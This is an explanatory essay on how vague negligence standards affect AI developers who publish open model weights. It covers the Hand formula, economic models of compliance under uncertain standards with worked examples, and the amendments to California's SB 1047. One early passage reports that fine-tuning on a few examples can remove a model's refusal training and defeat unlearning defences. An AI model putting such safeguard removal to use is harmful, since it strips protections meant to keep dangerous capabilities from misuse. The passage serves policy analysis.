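# Vague Reasonable-Care Standards and the Open Release of AI Models

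## Open-weight release, negligence and vague standards

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. In the United States, a developer whose published model contributes to an injury may be sued for negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Reasonable care has no fixed definition, and a jury decides what it required only after the harm has happened, perhaps years after the release. Economists and lawyers have studied since at least the 1980s how people behave when they must act before they know what the law will require of them. The same problem arose in 2024 in the dispute over SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care.

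### Hosted and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weight model lets people download the weights themselves. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code.

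A company can release the weights of a hosted model whenever it likes, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people share models and code, can take a model down. This makes casual misuse harder, but anyone who has saved a copy can post it elsewhere. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open model, because the publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it, while a host can correct the model for every user at once.

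Users can also retrain a model they have downloaded. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, can undo this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that as few as ten unrelated training examples have defeated advanced methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most users lack the skill to do this, but one capable team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else to use.

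Some protections last after release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, can be ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences added afterwards, although a user may still give the model the missing information later. The largest models also take a great deal of computing power to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of this added risk at the frontier.

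Unlike a host, a publisher of weights also can't watch for patterns of abuse or close accounts when copies run on other people's machines, and will struggle to trace a particular misuse to its source. People misuse hosted models too, and some hosts sell fine-tuning services that can override the safeguards. But a publisher of weights has to take nearly every useful precaution before release, so a court hearing a negligence claim would mostly be judging the decision to release and the preparations for it.

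The reasons to publish a model's weights are substantial, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. Researchers can study how the model works internally. Organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own machines, speakers of languages that commercial firms neglect can adapt it, and network defenders can use it without depending on a supplier. A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access through an interface followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

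### What a plaintiff must prove

A person who sues in negligence must establish that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the state's model jury instruction, lists three elements for the jury to decide: that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty.

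Negligence law can apply to AI developers without a special statute. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argue that developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. They imagine a company that releases a powerful system without examining how people might misuse it and without effective safeguards. A criminal then uses it to write a computer worm that causes millions of dollars in damage. They think the company would plausibly be liable, but the claim could fail at several points.

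Duty is usually easy to establish in a negligence case. It is harder to establish when a criminal uses a developer's model to harm someone, because American courts often hold that nobody has a duty to prevent a third party from doing harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes exceptions, including cases where the defendant actively increased the danger. When California judges consider whether to exempt a whole category of conduct from the duty of care, they weigh factors including the foreseeability of the harm, the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community and the availability of insurance.

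Under the California jury instruction *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors determine breach by deciding how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The test is objective. Choi explains that an unpaid hobbyist who builds models would have to know what any reasonably prudent model builder knows, but neither hobbyists nor professionals would have to apply research that practitioners have not yet absorbed. Following industry practice helps a defendant but does not rule out a breach, since a whole industry can be careless.

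To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection is not too remote or unforeseeable. Both can be hard to prove in claims about published weights. If the attacker could have done the same damage with another model, the release may not have been a but-for cause. Policy analysts ask a similar question about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing technology already allows. Choi thinks the developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable if a third party has retrained the model so that it behaves quite differently from the original. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI experts and the companies themselves have publicly warned of serious misuse, which makes it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable.

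Finally, damage normally means bodily injury or property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, and a developer is not liable in negligence for a reckless release that happens to do no harm.

### The Hand formula

The best-known account of what makes conduct unreasonable comes from a shipping case. In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour shortly after men from a tug had adjusted their mooring lines. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore and stayed away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

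Was the owner careless in leaving her unattended? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered for a federal appeals court that it depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

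Perry (2024), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, gives an example that shows how the test works and where it can go wrong. Slowing a bus down would cost $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, for instance by removing a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500,000 injury. Because slowing down costs less than the harm it prevents, a driver who keeps up speed is negligent. Now suppose that the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and that the delay would deprive patients of care worth $480. Slowing down then costs $530 in total, more than the $500 it saves, so people as a whole are better off if the bus keeps its speed. Perry argues that the traditional definition of negligence excludes the $480 because it falls on outsiders, so the driver is still liable.

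The most complete precaution available to a publisher of open weights is not to publish. Much of the burden of that precaution falls on researchers, small firms and other users, who are in a similar position to the medical staff. A court that counted only the developer's own loss would set the burden of precaution (B) too low and find a breach in some releases that were worth making. California judges consider consequences for the community when they decide whether a duty exists, but the jury decides breach in a separate step.

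Courts rarely have figures like Perry's. Hand put no numbers into his formula, and he denied that any general rule could settle when a barge needs an attendant. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law whose text appears in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, keeps the three factors without the arithmetic. Hand held only that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working hours of daylight, given how busy the wartime harbour was. He left open whether the same was true at night. He also separated the effects of the lapse from the rest of the damage. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the owner recovered in full for the collision but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

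### Rules, standards and kinds of doubt

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. The owner of the *Anna C* was held to a standard, and learned in January 1947 what it should have done in January 1944. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question, since a rule can be simple or very elaborate.

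Drivers are subject to both rules and standards. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 708. Maximum Speed Limit* (2025) lists general limits of 65 miles per hour, 55 on undivided two-lane highways and 70 in selected places. These are rules, or bright lines, and a driver can check them against the speedometer. California also requires every driver to go at a reasonable speed for the traffic, weather, visibility and state of the road. This is a standard, and a jury decides whether 50 was reasonable in fog. A numerical limit is easier to obey but cruder, because it forbids 75 on an empty road in perfect weather and permits 60 in fog. California therefore does not let the rule displace the standard. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 706. Basic Speed Law* (2025), a driver who kept to the posted limit may still have been negligent. For AI, "reasonable care" is a standard,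 while a bright line might be an amount of computation used in training or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Vagueness is only one source of doubt about how a lawsuit will end. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* separates doubt about what the law requires from doubt about facts, detection and the size of the sanction. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour leaves no doubt about what the law requires, but the radar gun may misread, the police may be elsewhere, and the fine may vary.

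A developer's legal uncertainty would include not knowing whether reasonable care requires testing only the released model or also versions that an attacker has fine-tuned. How well the developer ran its tests is a factual question. Detection and causation are also uncertain, because someone whose bank password a thief stole with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Damages depend on the harm and could exceed everything the company owns. A more precise definition of care would remove the legal uncertainty but leave most of the other uncertainty.

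Businesses seem to value legal certainty for its own sake. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), Baker and Raskolnikov's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of their own paper, cites a survey of 2,580 businesses in which three quarters were willing to pay higher taxes for clarity about acceptable tax planning. This preference shows that legal uncertainty is costly to firms, but not how they respond to it.

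People facing a vague standard of care might overcomply, taking more care than the avoided harm justifies, like a bus company that spends $800 to prevent $500 of expected injuries. Or they might undercomply, taking too little care. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, found that uncertainty can lead to either. People might also give up the activity altogether. This is overdeterrence if they stop because of legal risk and the activity's benefits to society exceed its harms, as when the bus company closes a route that was worth running.

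A developer overcomplies if it adds six months of testing when there is little left to find. It is overdeterred if fear of a lawsuit leads it to keep its weights private when publishing them would have done more good than harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that tort liability can overdeter developers, more so when they must pay even for harms they took all due care to avoid.

A developer's decision to withhold a model's weights does not prove that the law deters too much. The company may earn more by selling access, or the model may be too dangerous to publish, in which case the law has worked as intended. In the remaining cases, the dispute is over whether uncertainty about what a court will call reasonable leads developers to withhold weights that would do more good than harm, and whether a clearer rule would work better. Any fixed rule, like a speed limit, would still stop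 some safe releases and allow some dangerous ones.

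## What economic theory predicts when the standard is uncertain

A driver who knows the speed limit has a legal reason to slow down to the limit but not below it. If the driver knows only that a jury may later decide what speed was reasonable, there is a legal reason to keep slowing down, because every reduction in speed makes a finding of negligence a little less likely. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, studied how people respond to this uncertainty. The mathematics takes only a few lines and is in Calfee and Craswell's 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

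### Why doubt can lead to too much care or too little

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on testing and safeguards before releasing a model. The expected harm to other people, H(x), falls as spending rises, but each extra million reduces it by less than the one before. The best level of spending for society minimizes x + H(x), the total cost of care and expected harm. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

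The developer pays for the harm only if a court finds a breach and the victim manages to collect. Let P(x) be the chance that a court finds x too low, and let q be the enforcement chance, the probability that someone traces the harm to the developer, sues and gets paid if there was a breach. The developer then wants to minimise

x + q × P(x) × H(x).

Extra care lowers the expected damages in two ways. There is less harm to pay for, and there is less chance of having to pay for any of it. If |H′| and |P′| are the rates at which harm and the chance of breach fall as care rises, the developer's saving from one more dollar of care is

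q × (P × |H′| + |P′| × H).

At the socially best level of care, |H′| equals 1, so the saving is q(P + |P′|H). If this is more than 1, the developer gains by spending more than the best level and overcomplies. If it is less than 1, the developer spends less than that level.

If a developer were certain to pay for all the harm it caused, q and P would equal 1, taking more care would not change its odds of liability, and it would save exactly one dollar for each dollar of harm it prevented. Any chance of escaping liability, whether because courts may be lenient or because nobody sues, reduces this saving and leads to undercompliance. The term |P′|H has the opposite effect. A developer that takes slightly more care prevents only slightly more harm, but it may also avoid liability for all the harm that remains. The developer gains from this but society does not, because the victims bear that harm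 instead. The gain is largest when substantial expected harm remains even at the right level of care.

Calfee and Craswell use the example of a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields, and they measure how much risk the railway takes rather than how much care. They also combine every chance of escaping liability into a single probability. Separating q from P doesn't change their result, but it shows which part of the problem a clearer standard could solve.

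Vague laws can cause overcompliance even when defendants are not risk-averse, although risk aversion is a common explanation and can add to the effect. Calfee and Craswell assume that everyone is risk-neutral, which means that a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million is as bad as losing $1 million for certain. A risk-neutral developer still overcomplies if a little more care lowers its chance of liability by enough.

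### A worked example

Let the expected harm be H = 100/(1 + x), where x is the developer's spending on care and both are in millions of dollars. Expected harm is $100 million with no care, $20 million with $4 million of care, and $10 million with $9 million of care. The best level of care is $9 million, which minimizes the combined cost of care and harm at $19 million. The developer does not know what standard a court will apply, but believes it is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5 million and $13 million, so the average standard it expects equals the best level of care.

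If enforcement is certain (q = 1), a developer that spends $9 million on care has a 50% chance of being in breach and faces expected damages of $5 million. Spending another $1 million would reduce the harm from $10 million to $9.09 million and the chance of breach to 37.5%. Expected damages would then fall by $1.59 million, to $3.41 million, which more than covers the extra spending. The developer keeps spending until it reaches $12.23 million, when the chance of breach is about 10% and further care would cost more than it saves in expected damages.

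With weaker enforcement the result reverses:

| Enforcement chance (q) | Care under the vague standard (5 to 13) | Care under a clear standard of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.23 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8.35 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

At the best level of care, each extra dollar spent on care saves the developer $1.75 if the chance of enforcement, q, is 1, but only 87.5 cents if q is 0.5 and 35 cents if q is 0.2. The developer overcomplies when q is above about 0.57 and undercomplies when it is below. At 0.2, it spends less on care than any court would accept and treats the occasional damages award as a business expense.

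A clear standard of $9 million removes the reason to spend more as a safety margin, so care at q = 1 falls from $12.23 million to $9 million. At q = 0.5 the clear standard raises care, because spending $9 million protects the developer completely, while the cheapest way of breaking the law would cost $13.14 million in care and expected damages. At q = 0.2 complying still costs $9 million, but ignoring the standard costs only $7.94 million. Once the chance of enforcement, q, drops below a quarter, this developer will ignore even a clear standard.

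In this example, the underspending mistake costs society more than the overspending one. Spending $12.23 million on care instead of $9 million raises the total cost to society from $19 million to $19.79 million. Spending only $3.47 million raises it to $25.83 million, because the first few million dollars spent on care prevent so much harm. Another harm function would give different figures, but the comparison shows why the size of the error matters, as well as whether vague liability leads to too much care or too little.

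### How much doubt there is

The amount of overcompliance also depends on how far courts might disagree. In each row below enforcement is certain and the standard is 9 on average:

| Possible standards | Care chosen | Chance of satisfying the court | Developer's expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 9 | 9 | 100% | 9 |
| 8 to 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 to 13 | 12.23 | 90% | 12.96 |
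| 0 to 18 | 9.27 | 52% | 13.99 |

When the standard could lie anywhere from 8 to 10 million, spending one million more than the best amount removes all risk of liability, so the developer spends that much and no more. When the range is 5 to 13 million, removing all the risk takes more extra spending, but each increase up to that level is still worthwhile. When the range is 0 to 18 million, an extra million reduces the chance of breach by less than six percentage points, so the developer spends only slightly more than the best amount. With this widest range, an enforcement probability below about 0.95 turns slight overcompliance into undercompliance.

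All these ranges are symmetrical around the right answer. Calfee and Craswell show that symmetrical errors by courts can still affect behaviour, although earlier writers had suggested that only errors leaning one way would. In their main illustration, symmetrical errors produce overcompliance unless the best level of care reduces the risk almost to zero, in which case a careful defendant has little left to pay in damages.

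In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov (2017) re-ran the simulations from Craswell and Calfee's later journal article. In one of them, the best conduct has a score of 500, and lower scores mean more care. As the standard deviation of the courts' possible standards rises from 1 to 100, the score people choose falls from 497 to 407. It then climbs back to 500 at a standard deviation of 400 and reaches 626 at 1,000. Raskolnikov doubts that the widest ranges are realistic, since they give someone who makes no effort a better than 10% chance of winning in court. If he is right, vagueness alone will seldom cause undercompliance. But these simulations assume that every case comes before a court. For harms that are hard to trace, the chance of enforcement is likely to matter more than how vague the standard is.

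The chance of enforcement may also depend on how much care the defendant takes. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, notes that victims sue only when they expect to recover more than the lawsuit will cost. A victim with a 10% chance of winning $5 million has a claim worth $500,000, and will not spend $600,000 pursuing it. A defendant who takes enough care to lower victims' chances that far avoids the lawsuit, which is another reason to overcomply.

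Schwartz also describes models in which people can only obey the law or break it. In these models, court errors always weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose obeying costs $2 million and damages are $10 million. If courts decide 30% of cases wrongly, people who obey pay damages 30% of the time and people who disobey pay 70% of the time. Obeying then reduces expected damages by $4 million, which is more than it costs. If courts decide 45% of cases wrongly, obeying reduces expected damages by only $1 million, so people disobey. Overcompliance cannot occur in these models because nobody can be safer than the law requires.

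### Full and incremental damages

The results so far assume full damages, under which a developer in breach pays for all the harm. Under incremental damages, it pays only for the harm that lawful care would have prevented. Suppose a developer spends $9 million on care and a court later decides that it should have spent $10 million. If expected harm is $10 million at the lower spending and $9.09 million at the higher, the developer expects to pay $10 million under full damages and $0.91 million under incremental damages.

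Under incremental damages, a developer that narrowly misses the standard therefore pays very little, so it has little reason to add a safety margin. The term |P′|H drops out of the calculation. At the best level of care, an extra dollar spent on care saves the developer only q × P dollars, which is less than a dollar unless it is certain to be liable. Calfee and Craswell conclude that uncertainty under this rule can only lead to undercompliance. In the worked example, with enforcement certain and a standard between 5 and 13, care falls from 12.23 to 7.38.

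Incremental damages also keep an excessive standard from causing excessive care. Schwartz retells an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan about a cricket ground that needs a fence. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly insists on eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped and a ten-foot fence did not, the extra foot costs more than it saves, so the owner builds to ten feet. Similarly, if every court mistakenly requires $13 million of care from the developer, it spends that amount under full damages but only $9 million under incremental damages, because the last $4 million would save it only $2.86 million in damages.

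Incremental damages do worse than full damages when enforcement is weak, even if the law is clear. With a known standard of 9 and a 0.5 chance of enforcement, the developer complies fully under full damages but spends only $6.07 million under incremental damages.

The *Anna C* ruling came close to applying incremental damages, since the barge's owner had to share only the loss that an attendant could have prevented. Schwartz thinks courts may separate preventable from unpreventable harm when this is easy, as with the height of a ball, and otherwise make the defendant pay for all the harm. When a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, for instance, it is hard to tell whether the car would have missed at a lawful speed. In a claim over an AI model, the incentive to overcomply would depend partly on whether the parties could show what an omitted test or safeguard would have achieved.

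### Adjusting damages or the standard

Traditional advice on deterrence is to multiply the penalty by one over the chance of having to pay it. If wrongdoers pay one time in four, they should pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that this is correct for incremental damages but not for full damages. With the standard between $5 million and $13 million and enforcement certain, a developer that spends $9 million on care has an even chance of liability, so the traditional multiplier is 2. Doubling incremental damages leads the developer to spend exactly $9 million, but doubling full damages raises its spending to $13 million.

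For full damages the right multiplier is one over q(P + |P′|H), which also allows for the incentive to improve the odds. It can be below one, so that courts should award less than the harm:

| Enforcement chance (q) | Traditional multiplier | Correct multiplier for full damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.86 |

Another option is to change the payment for the slightest breach, which is zero under incremental damages and the whole remaining harm under full damages. In the example with certain enforcement, an initial payment of $4 million plus incremental damages would lead the developer to take the right level of care. But to calculate that figure, a court would have to know how uncertain the developer had been.

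Calfee and Craswell also describe two schemes that would work however the uncertainty was distributed. A court could set damages at the harm divided by each defendant's own probability of liability, so that everyone would on average pay for all the harm they caused. But the most careless defendants, who are most likely to lose, would then have their damages multiplied the least. Alternatively, careful defendants could receive a payment for exceeding the standard, just as careless ones pay for falling short, but everybody would then have to come to court.

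Legislators or judges could instead change the standard and leave damages alone. When enforcement is certain, lowering the range of possible standards from 5–13 to 1–9 makes the developer choose 9. When the chance of enforcement is 0.5, raising the range to 7–15 has the same result. With this approach, legislators or judges may have to aim above or below the right level of care to get the developer to choose it.

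Under full damages, a slightly stricter standard can also sometimes lead to less care, as Calfee and Craswell found. In the example, this happens when the chance of enforcement is 0.2. If possible standards run from 4 to 12, the developer spends $4.70 million because it has some chance of satisfying a lenient court. If they run from 5 to 13, it stops trying to meet the standard and spends only $3.47 million.

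Both remedies require somebody to know whether the uncertain standard is producing too much care or too little. Calfee and Craswell add that very little is known about how changing the wording of a standard, usually through jury instructions, affects verdicts. A legislature that replaced "reasonable care" with a stricter phrase could not be sure how far the range of verdicts would shift, or whether it would also widen.

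Victims respond to uncertainty too. If the standard is clear and defendants always meet it, victims know they will bear any loss, so they have a full incentive to protect themselves. If uncertainty gives them a chance of compensation, they take less care. Courts can deny damages to careless victims, but this gives defendants another way to escape liability. If there is a 40% chance that a court will find the victim careless, and enforcement is otherwise certain, the developer's care falls from 12.23 to 9.25.

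### Risk aversion and unknown odds

Risk aversion makes overcompliance more likely under full damages, as Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix. A developer that spends $12.23 million still has a 10% chance of paying $7.56 million in damages. Spending another $0.77 million would remove that risk but save only $0.73 million in expected damages, so a risk-neutral developer doesn't spend it. A developer willing to pay even $50,000 more than the expected savings to remove the risk spends the full $13 million.

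Economists usually treat large companies as risk-neutral because their shareholders can spread their money across many firms. That assumption may not hold when a single judgment could bankrupt the company, when it would struggle to raise cash, or when managers fear for their own jobs. A small developer might therefore respond more strongly than a large one to the same vague law, although bankruptcy also limits how much it would have to pay.

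The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows the odds. Economists use the term ambiguity for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Raskolnikov observes that if a lawyer puts the chance of success at 95%, the true figure cannot be much higher, while a lawyer who puts it at 50% may admit that it could be 40% or 60%. Ambiguity is therefore greatest for conduct in the middle of the range. A client who dislikes ambiguity has another reason to choose conduct that almost certainly complies, or to avoid the question, for instance by keeping a model on its own servers. Raskolnikov wrote in 2017 that research on attitudes to ambiguity had barely begun.

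### When uncertainty hurts firms

A firm can dislike uncertainty without taking more care because of it. In the worked example, the developer's expected cost rises from $9 million to $13.99 million as the standard becomes vaguer, while its care rises and then falls. Baker and Raskolnikov examined this cost separately, asking when a risk-neutral firm is worse off under a law that is less certain but the same on average.

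Their main example is a livestock farm that must decide how much of its waste to capture to avoid being classed as a "significant" polluter. The regulator is more likely to act the further a farm falls short of the requirement. Suppose the farm captures 50% of its waste. It would be safe if the law required exactly 50%, but the law might require either 30% or 70%. If the requirement is 30%, the farm gets no reward for exceeding it. If it is 70%, the farm is well short and likely to face enforcement. Greater uncertainty therefore hurts the farm whenever enforcement concentrates on the worst violations or penalties rise with the size of the violation. If neither condition holds, uncertainty could help or hurt the farm.

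Other kinds of uncertainty leave a risk-neutral firm no worse off. An inspection rate that is equally likely to be 10% or 30% produces the same expected fine as a certain rate of 20%, and a similar spread in the size of the fine also leaves the expected fine unchanged. Uncertainty even helps when a firm needs advance approval from a cautious regulator, who approves only proposals that clear the standard comfortably. A vague standard gives the firm some chance that the regulator will settle on a very low requirement. If the requirement turns out to be very high, the firm only gets the refusal it would have received anyway.

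These results may explain why most of the businesses in the tax survey would pay for clarity even if they were not risk-averse. They also suggest that a government that wants to keep firms guessing does less damage by hiding its inspection plans than by leaving the law vague. But a firm's preference for clarity does not show that clarity is good for everyone else, since the developer in the example also prefers weak enforcement.

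Raskolnikov asks how likely a firm's chosen conduct is to be lawful, because for many laws nobody knows the socially best level of conduct. In his simulations, more certainty generally leads people to choose conduct that is more likely to hold up in court, even when they make less effort. In the worked example, too, as the range of standards narrows from 0–18 to 5–13 and then to 8–10, care rises from 9.27 to 12.23 and then falls to 10, but the chance of satisfying the court rises from 52% to 90% to 100%. Regulators who keep the law vague to frighten people into behaving well may therefore get less compliance even as people make more effort.

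He also disagrees with Calfee and Craswell about multipliers. They treat every chance of escaping a penalty alike, whereas he would multiply penalties only to make up for violations that go undetected. If the legislature chose a vague standard on purpose, a firm that has a 90% chance of being within the law should not face a penalty that cancels the benefit of acting. In the developer's case, if the chance of enforcement is 0.2, a multiplier of 5 would restore the incentives of certain enforcement and return care to 12.23. That is sensible if the aim is compliance, but it is still more care than society needs.

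Raskolnikov adds that beliefs about what a vague law requires can change even when the law does not. He describes, from his own practice, lawyers who advise that a company can probably satisfy a requirement to transfer "substantially all" its assets by transferring 80%. If the authorities do not object, lawyers come to regard 80% as safe, and clients press them to approve lower percentages. A standard that initially causes overcompliance may therefore cause less of it over time unless courts or regulators object.

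### When uncertainty might be useful

The developer in the example always releases its model and decides only how much care to take. If it could also abandon the release, uncertainty could lead it to do so by raising the cost it faces. With certain enforcement, the release costs the developer $9 million under a clear standard, although the total cost to society in care and harm is $19 million. The vague standard (5 to 13) raises the developer's cost to $12.96 million. A developer that would earn $11 million would therefore release the model under the clear standard but not under the vague one. Whether society loses from this depends on how much other people would have gained. If they would have gained $15 million, the total benefit of $26 million exceeds the $19 million cost, so society loses a worthwhile release. If they would have gained only $2 million, the total benefit of $13 million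 is less than the cost, so the vague standard prevents a release that was not worth making.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, argues that some uncertainty can improve decisions about whether to act. In his model, the regulator can roughly observe how serious an action is but not how much the firm gains from it. A clear threshold allows every action below it and, if the penalty is high enough, deters every action above it, regardless of how much the firm gains. An uncertain threshold makes firms near it weigh a possible penalty against their own benefit, so only those with a lot to gain go ahead.

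Lang's numerical example shows why uncertainty can raise welfare. The firms' private benefits range from 0 to 600, the penalty is 600, and a clear threshold blocks actions whose expected harm exceeds 300. Under that threshold, a firm that would gain 50 by causing harm of 200 goes ahead, and a firm that would gain 550 by causing harm of 400 does not. Both outcomes are bad for society. If the regulator's measurement can instead be wrong by up to 300 in either direction, the first firm has a one-in-three chance of a penalty and the second a two-in-three chance, so their expected penalties are 200 and 400. Each firm's expected penalty now equals the harm it would cause, and both make the right choice. In one version of the example, uncertainty raises welfare by 30%.

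The benefit depends on the regulator setting the threshold correctly and on the uncertainty not being too great. Lang also acknowledges that vague laws can make corruption easier and lead firms to waste money on preparing evidence, and he does not recommend making laws ambiguous on purpose. Uncertainty also cannot pick out the valuable actions when the benefits go mainly to outsiders. Firms in Lang's model decide according to their own gains, so they drop an action that earns them little even if it would do other people a great deal of good.

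In *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) model how much care people take when the cost of care differs from person to person. Negligence law mostly applies the same standard to everyone. When that standard is clear, people with low costs take only the care it requires, and people with high costs increase their care to meet it. In one example, the standard is one unit of care. Someone whose costs are a quarter of the average ought to take two units, and someone whose costs are two and a quarter times the average ought to take two thirds of a unit, but both take exactly one. Only people whose costs are more than four times the average ignore the standard.

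Uncertainty breaks up this bunching. When people don't know exactly where liability ends, each weighs the cost of a little more care against a slightly better chance of avoiding liability, and those with lower costs of care take more of it. As uncertainty grows, the total cost of accidents and precautions first rises because people overcomply, then falls almost to the ideal level. It rises again when the law becomes so unpredictable that care hardly affects whether someone is held liable. In this way, a law with a single simple standard can use what people know about their own costs, which a court or legislature could discover only at considerable expense.

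Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci think people's guesses about the law may also help. Someone who does not know what a reasonable person would do will partly judge by their own situation. A person who finds care easy will tend to assume that others do too and that courts expect a lot, while a person who finds it hard will expect courts to be more lenient. Each ends up believing that the law requires something close to what would be best in their own case.

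This works only while people are mistaken about the common standard, and experience may correct them. People may also persuade themselves that the law permits whatever suits them. The effect is harmful when a law penalises "abnormally dangerous" activities, because people who run dangerous operations tend to see their own level of danger as normal and so underestimate their chance of a penalty.

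## What SB 1047 would have required of a developer releasing weights

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. Legislators amended it ten times before passing it in August, and twice changed the test of whether a developer had done enough.

### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

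California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 8 April, would have required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. The developer had to leave a margin for safety. It also had to count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which made the test especially hard for anyone planning to publish weights. A developer that could make this "positive safety determination" would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties. If it made an honest mistake, it would have stayed within the law by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until it complied.

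In the 5 June version, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers still had to make the judgement before training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers could not test a model that did not yet exist. It also argued that the bill would stop them from training frontier models at all. That was an overstatement, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it met the other duties.

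Later in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption. The committee saw little reason to exempt some models from a bill that treated every model above a certain size as risky. The bill would still have required "reasonable assurance", in the developer's written safety plan, that neither the model nor modified copies of it would pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

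The last change came on 15 August, when the Assembly's appropriations committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 with amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care was the most common standard in existing tort law and put the emphasis on testing and reducing risk.

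The amendments were also a response to industry pressure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the AI company Anthropic had written to a legislator on 23 July proposing that the bill hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments removed the perjury penalty for false certifications and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

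The new wording shifted the legal standard from the safety of the model to the conduct of the developer. A developer that had run every known test and still had serious doubts could hardly have given reasonable assurance that its model was safe. It might still have shown reasonable care if a reasonable developer with the same doubts would have released the model. The new duty was less demanding, but it was no easier to know in advance what a court would accept.

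The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

### Which models and harms the bill covered

The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor applied to a "covered model", meaning one whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell to $50 million, a developer could have used twice as many before the bill applied. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would have changed only with inflation. The Assembly committee observed in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill was aimed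 at future models.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the same duties. Anyone who fell short of either threshold would have had no duties as a developer. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, interprets this to mean that the original developer would have remained responsible for every smaller modification.

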